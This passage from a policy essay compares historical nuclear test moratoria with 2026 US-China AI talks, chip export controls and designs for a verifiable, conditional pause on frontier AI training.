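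An open legislative pause and a safety standard no one can meet are about equally bad at showing other countries that training has stopped. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A company could do that inside a data center that legally serves customers the rest of the year. Satellite images can reveal the building and help estimate how much power it uses, but they can't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. Published licence refusals don't solve this problem, because a refusal proves only that somebody applied.

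Inspectors could find out more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls giving evaluators employee-like access the key step for verifying any slowdown, and he has committed Anthropic to doing so. That might satisfy American officials, but Chinese officials would have to trust an American organisation working inside an American company. They would presumably want their own inspectors, or at least instruments they had checked.

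### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Nuclear testing is the best historical comparison, because rival governments repeatedly stopped testing before they had a treaty and then watched what the others did. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Neither the United States nor Britain was impressed, because the Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and they were about to begin theirs. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations opened in Geneva on October 31. All three countries tested heavily until the deadline, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. After that none of them carried out an announced test for almost three years.

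The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspection. Small underground explosions look much like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted up to 20 visits a year to suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union offered three. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

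The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested the next day and carried out more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. A series that size takes long preparation, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready during the moratorium, which nobody had promised not to do. An AI pause would have the same gap if developers could stockpile chips and finish their designs during it.

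The United States had also used a gap in the moratorium. While it was in force, Los Alamos secretly ran about three dozen nuclear experiments, each releasing less energy than a pound of explosive. Eisenhower's advisers did not count them as weapons tests. A computing threshold would invite the same kind of argument, since a laboratory can learn a great deal from runs just below it.

In March 1962 President Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He largely reversed that position in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within eight weeks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy could do this without inspections because other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion from far away. The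 treaty left underground tests legal, and the superpowers carried out many hundreds of them. An AI training run is much more like an underground test, because it is hard to detect from abroad.

### The Soviet pause of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, that it could not verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had hurried through its own tests beforehand. Gorbachev extended the pause repeatedly while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, then resumed testing in February 1987.

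By Fearon's reasoning, the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests should have been a strong signal, since the Soviet military went without tests for 18 months and got nothing in return. But a pause that shows a country's willingness to stop can't make its rival want to stop. The moratorium failed in its main aim because the Reagan administration wanted to continue its own nuclear tests whether or not Gorbachev was sincere.

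The pause did help with inspection, though it's hard to know how much, because Gorbachev was opening up much of Soviet policy at the time. In July 1986 he let American scientists, working with the environmental group NRDC, install seismographs near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The instruments provided evidence that an announcement could not. Formal talks on testing began in late 1987, and by 1990 the two governments had agreed on monitoring rules for two 1970s treaties that had never come into force.

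### The 1992 American law

By 1992 Russia and France had suspended nuclear testing. Congress then put a clause in a spending bill, much as it later did for embryo editing. The clause stopped all American tests for nine months and afterwards allowed up to 15, mostly to check the safety of warheads. It banned tests after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. It also required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by the same date. President George H. W. Bush disliked the clause but signed the bill.

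Any foreign diplomat could read the law's scope, its limited list of exceptions, its schedule and its escape clause. President Clinton extended the initial pause and never conducted any of the 15 tests the law allowed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996, six days before the statutory deadline.

The law didn't bring this about alone. The Cold War was over, and Russia and France had stopped testing first. China still carried out seven more tests after Bush signed the law, the last in July 1996, and signed the treaty two months later. France resumed testing in 1995 for a final series. Both countries seem to have stopped when they had the data they wanted, as the Soviet Union had in 1958. A rival that is behind in AI might likewise praise an American pause but join it only after catching up.

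Congress's vote for a nuclear testing pause did not guarantee that the Senate would approve the test-ban treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two-thirds, and it has never come into force. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, which met the condition for lifting the American ban. The United States still did not resume testing, probably because its scientists had learned to check warheads without exploding them, whereas AI developers have no such substitute for training.

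### The US-China talks of 2026

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to anything that would slow it down. Their leaders discussed guardrails in Beijing in May, but Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything. In September, the two governments held an AI dialogue within their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who discussed AI risks were therefore also bargaining over tariffs.

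China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes AI as one of the eight items. Under the agreement, the two sides will hold an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The channel is useful, but neither government gave up any training, chips or secrecy to get it.

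American officials also sent contradictory signals. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed the notification system. But on the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. A proposal Bessent makes in negotiations does not bind the United States if the president tells voters the opposite.

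The November summit in Shenzhen produced even less in writing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails without specifying them. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention this. It reports Xi saying that the two countries "should" coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, which falls short of a commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

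Beijing and Washington would give up almost nothing by keeping even a signed version, since no general is known to want an AI to start a war unsupervised. By the test at the start of this section, the two governments should hardly change their estimates of each other. Their leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Do chip controls help or hurt a deal?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent saw no conflict between the new limits and the talks, but people who study the issue disagree sharply.

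Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their lead in computing power. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that supporting controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because the race to worry about is one between equals. By this argument, a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it.

Amodei promises in his September essay that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", but China has little reason to help preserve that lead. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause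 shaped by American companies. Salib still wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade, but as a way to get a deal that binds both sides.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the controls are outdated. In his view, China no longer wants to depend on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time, and the controls only speed up its move to suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say much the same. Bessent gave this view some support when he admitted that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. China probably wants the chips for now and hopes to do without them later. If so, the controls give Washington more bargaining power today than they will in a few years.

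Chip export controls are useful in a bargain only if China can get them lifted. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. So far, Washington has named no AI safety commitment that would get China more chips. Without one, Chinese officials have good reason to see the controls as a plan to stay ahead. An American pause would look much more sincere if Congress also stated what China could do to have the controls relaxed. The export clause in S. 4214 sets such a condition, but China could hardly meet it.

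### Leverage, imitation and conditions

Many people who fear a race still oppose stopping first. They argue that if American companies have already stopped, China can benefit without stopping too. If the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for two years while China continues at its old speed, China will end up 16 months ahead. The lead might be smaller, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer to learn from. But the United States kept testing nuclear weapons during Gorbachev's 18-month moratorium, and China might likewise continue developing AI during an American pause. The Sanders-Casar bill takes this risk because it seeks treaties but doesn't make the American pause depend on them.

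The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that any version would work. It expects every major power to distrust the others, refuse inspection and have a strong incentive to cheat, and it sees no way to force a large country to comply. These are serious objections, but the Soviet Union was also distrustful and refused inspection in 1960, and it later accepted American inspectors at its test sites.

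Supporters of a safety standard argue instead that other countries can copy it. China would find it humiliating to adopt an American pause, but its regulators could adopt a test for dangerous capabilities and call it their own. Gilad Abiri suggests something like this in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI Dialogue: What Should Be Discussed Next", 2026). Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong.

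This is a good argument for an achievable standard. A halting standard is hard for other countries to copy, because whether it stops development depends on how strictly officials apply it. If both countries required developers to "ensure" safety, the American agency might refuse everyone while the Chinese one approved everyone, and each could say it was following the agreed text. A limit of 10^26 operations leaves less room for such differences in interpretation.

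A conditional pause may persuade other countries more than either an open pause or a standard no one can meet. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. Suppose each month of a joint halt is worth 3 points to a country, each month of racing is worth 1, and each month of secretly training while the other side waits is worth 4. If the halt is meant to last 24 months but gives way to racing once someone discovers cheating, complying earns 72 points. Cheating for *m* months before discovery earns 3*m* + 24, so it beats complying only if it stays hidden for more than 16 months.

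Those numbers make the pause look better than it is, because a single secret run takes about a month and might give the cheater a lasting advantage. They also show how much depends on detection. The 1992 law could use a foreign nuclear test as its trigger because seismographs around the world would record one. If Congress lifted an AI pause whenever China trained a model above the threshold, the decision would rest on secret intelligence, and a president eager to resume could find intelligence to justify it. Congress could instead make the pause lapse if China refused to admit inspectors by a certain date, since everyone can observe a refusal.

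A safety standard is hard to make conditional on what other countries do. If an agency has found that a model is too dangerous to train, the model does not become safer because a Chinese company is training a similar one. Congress could order the agency to approve the model anyway, but that would show that the standard had been about more than safety.
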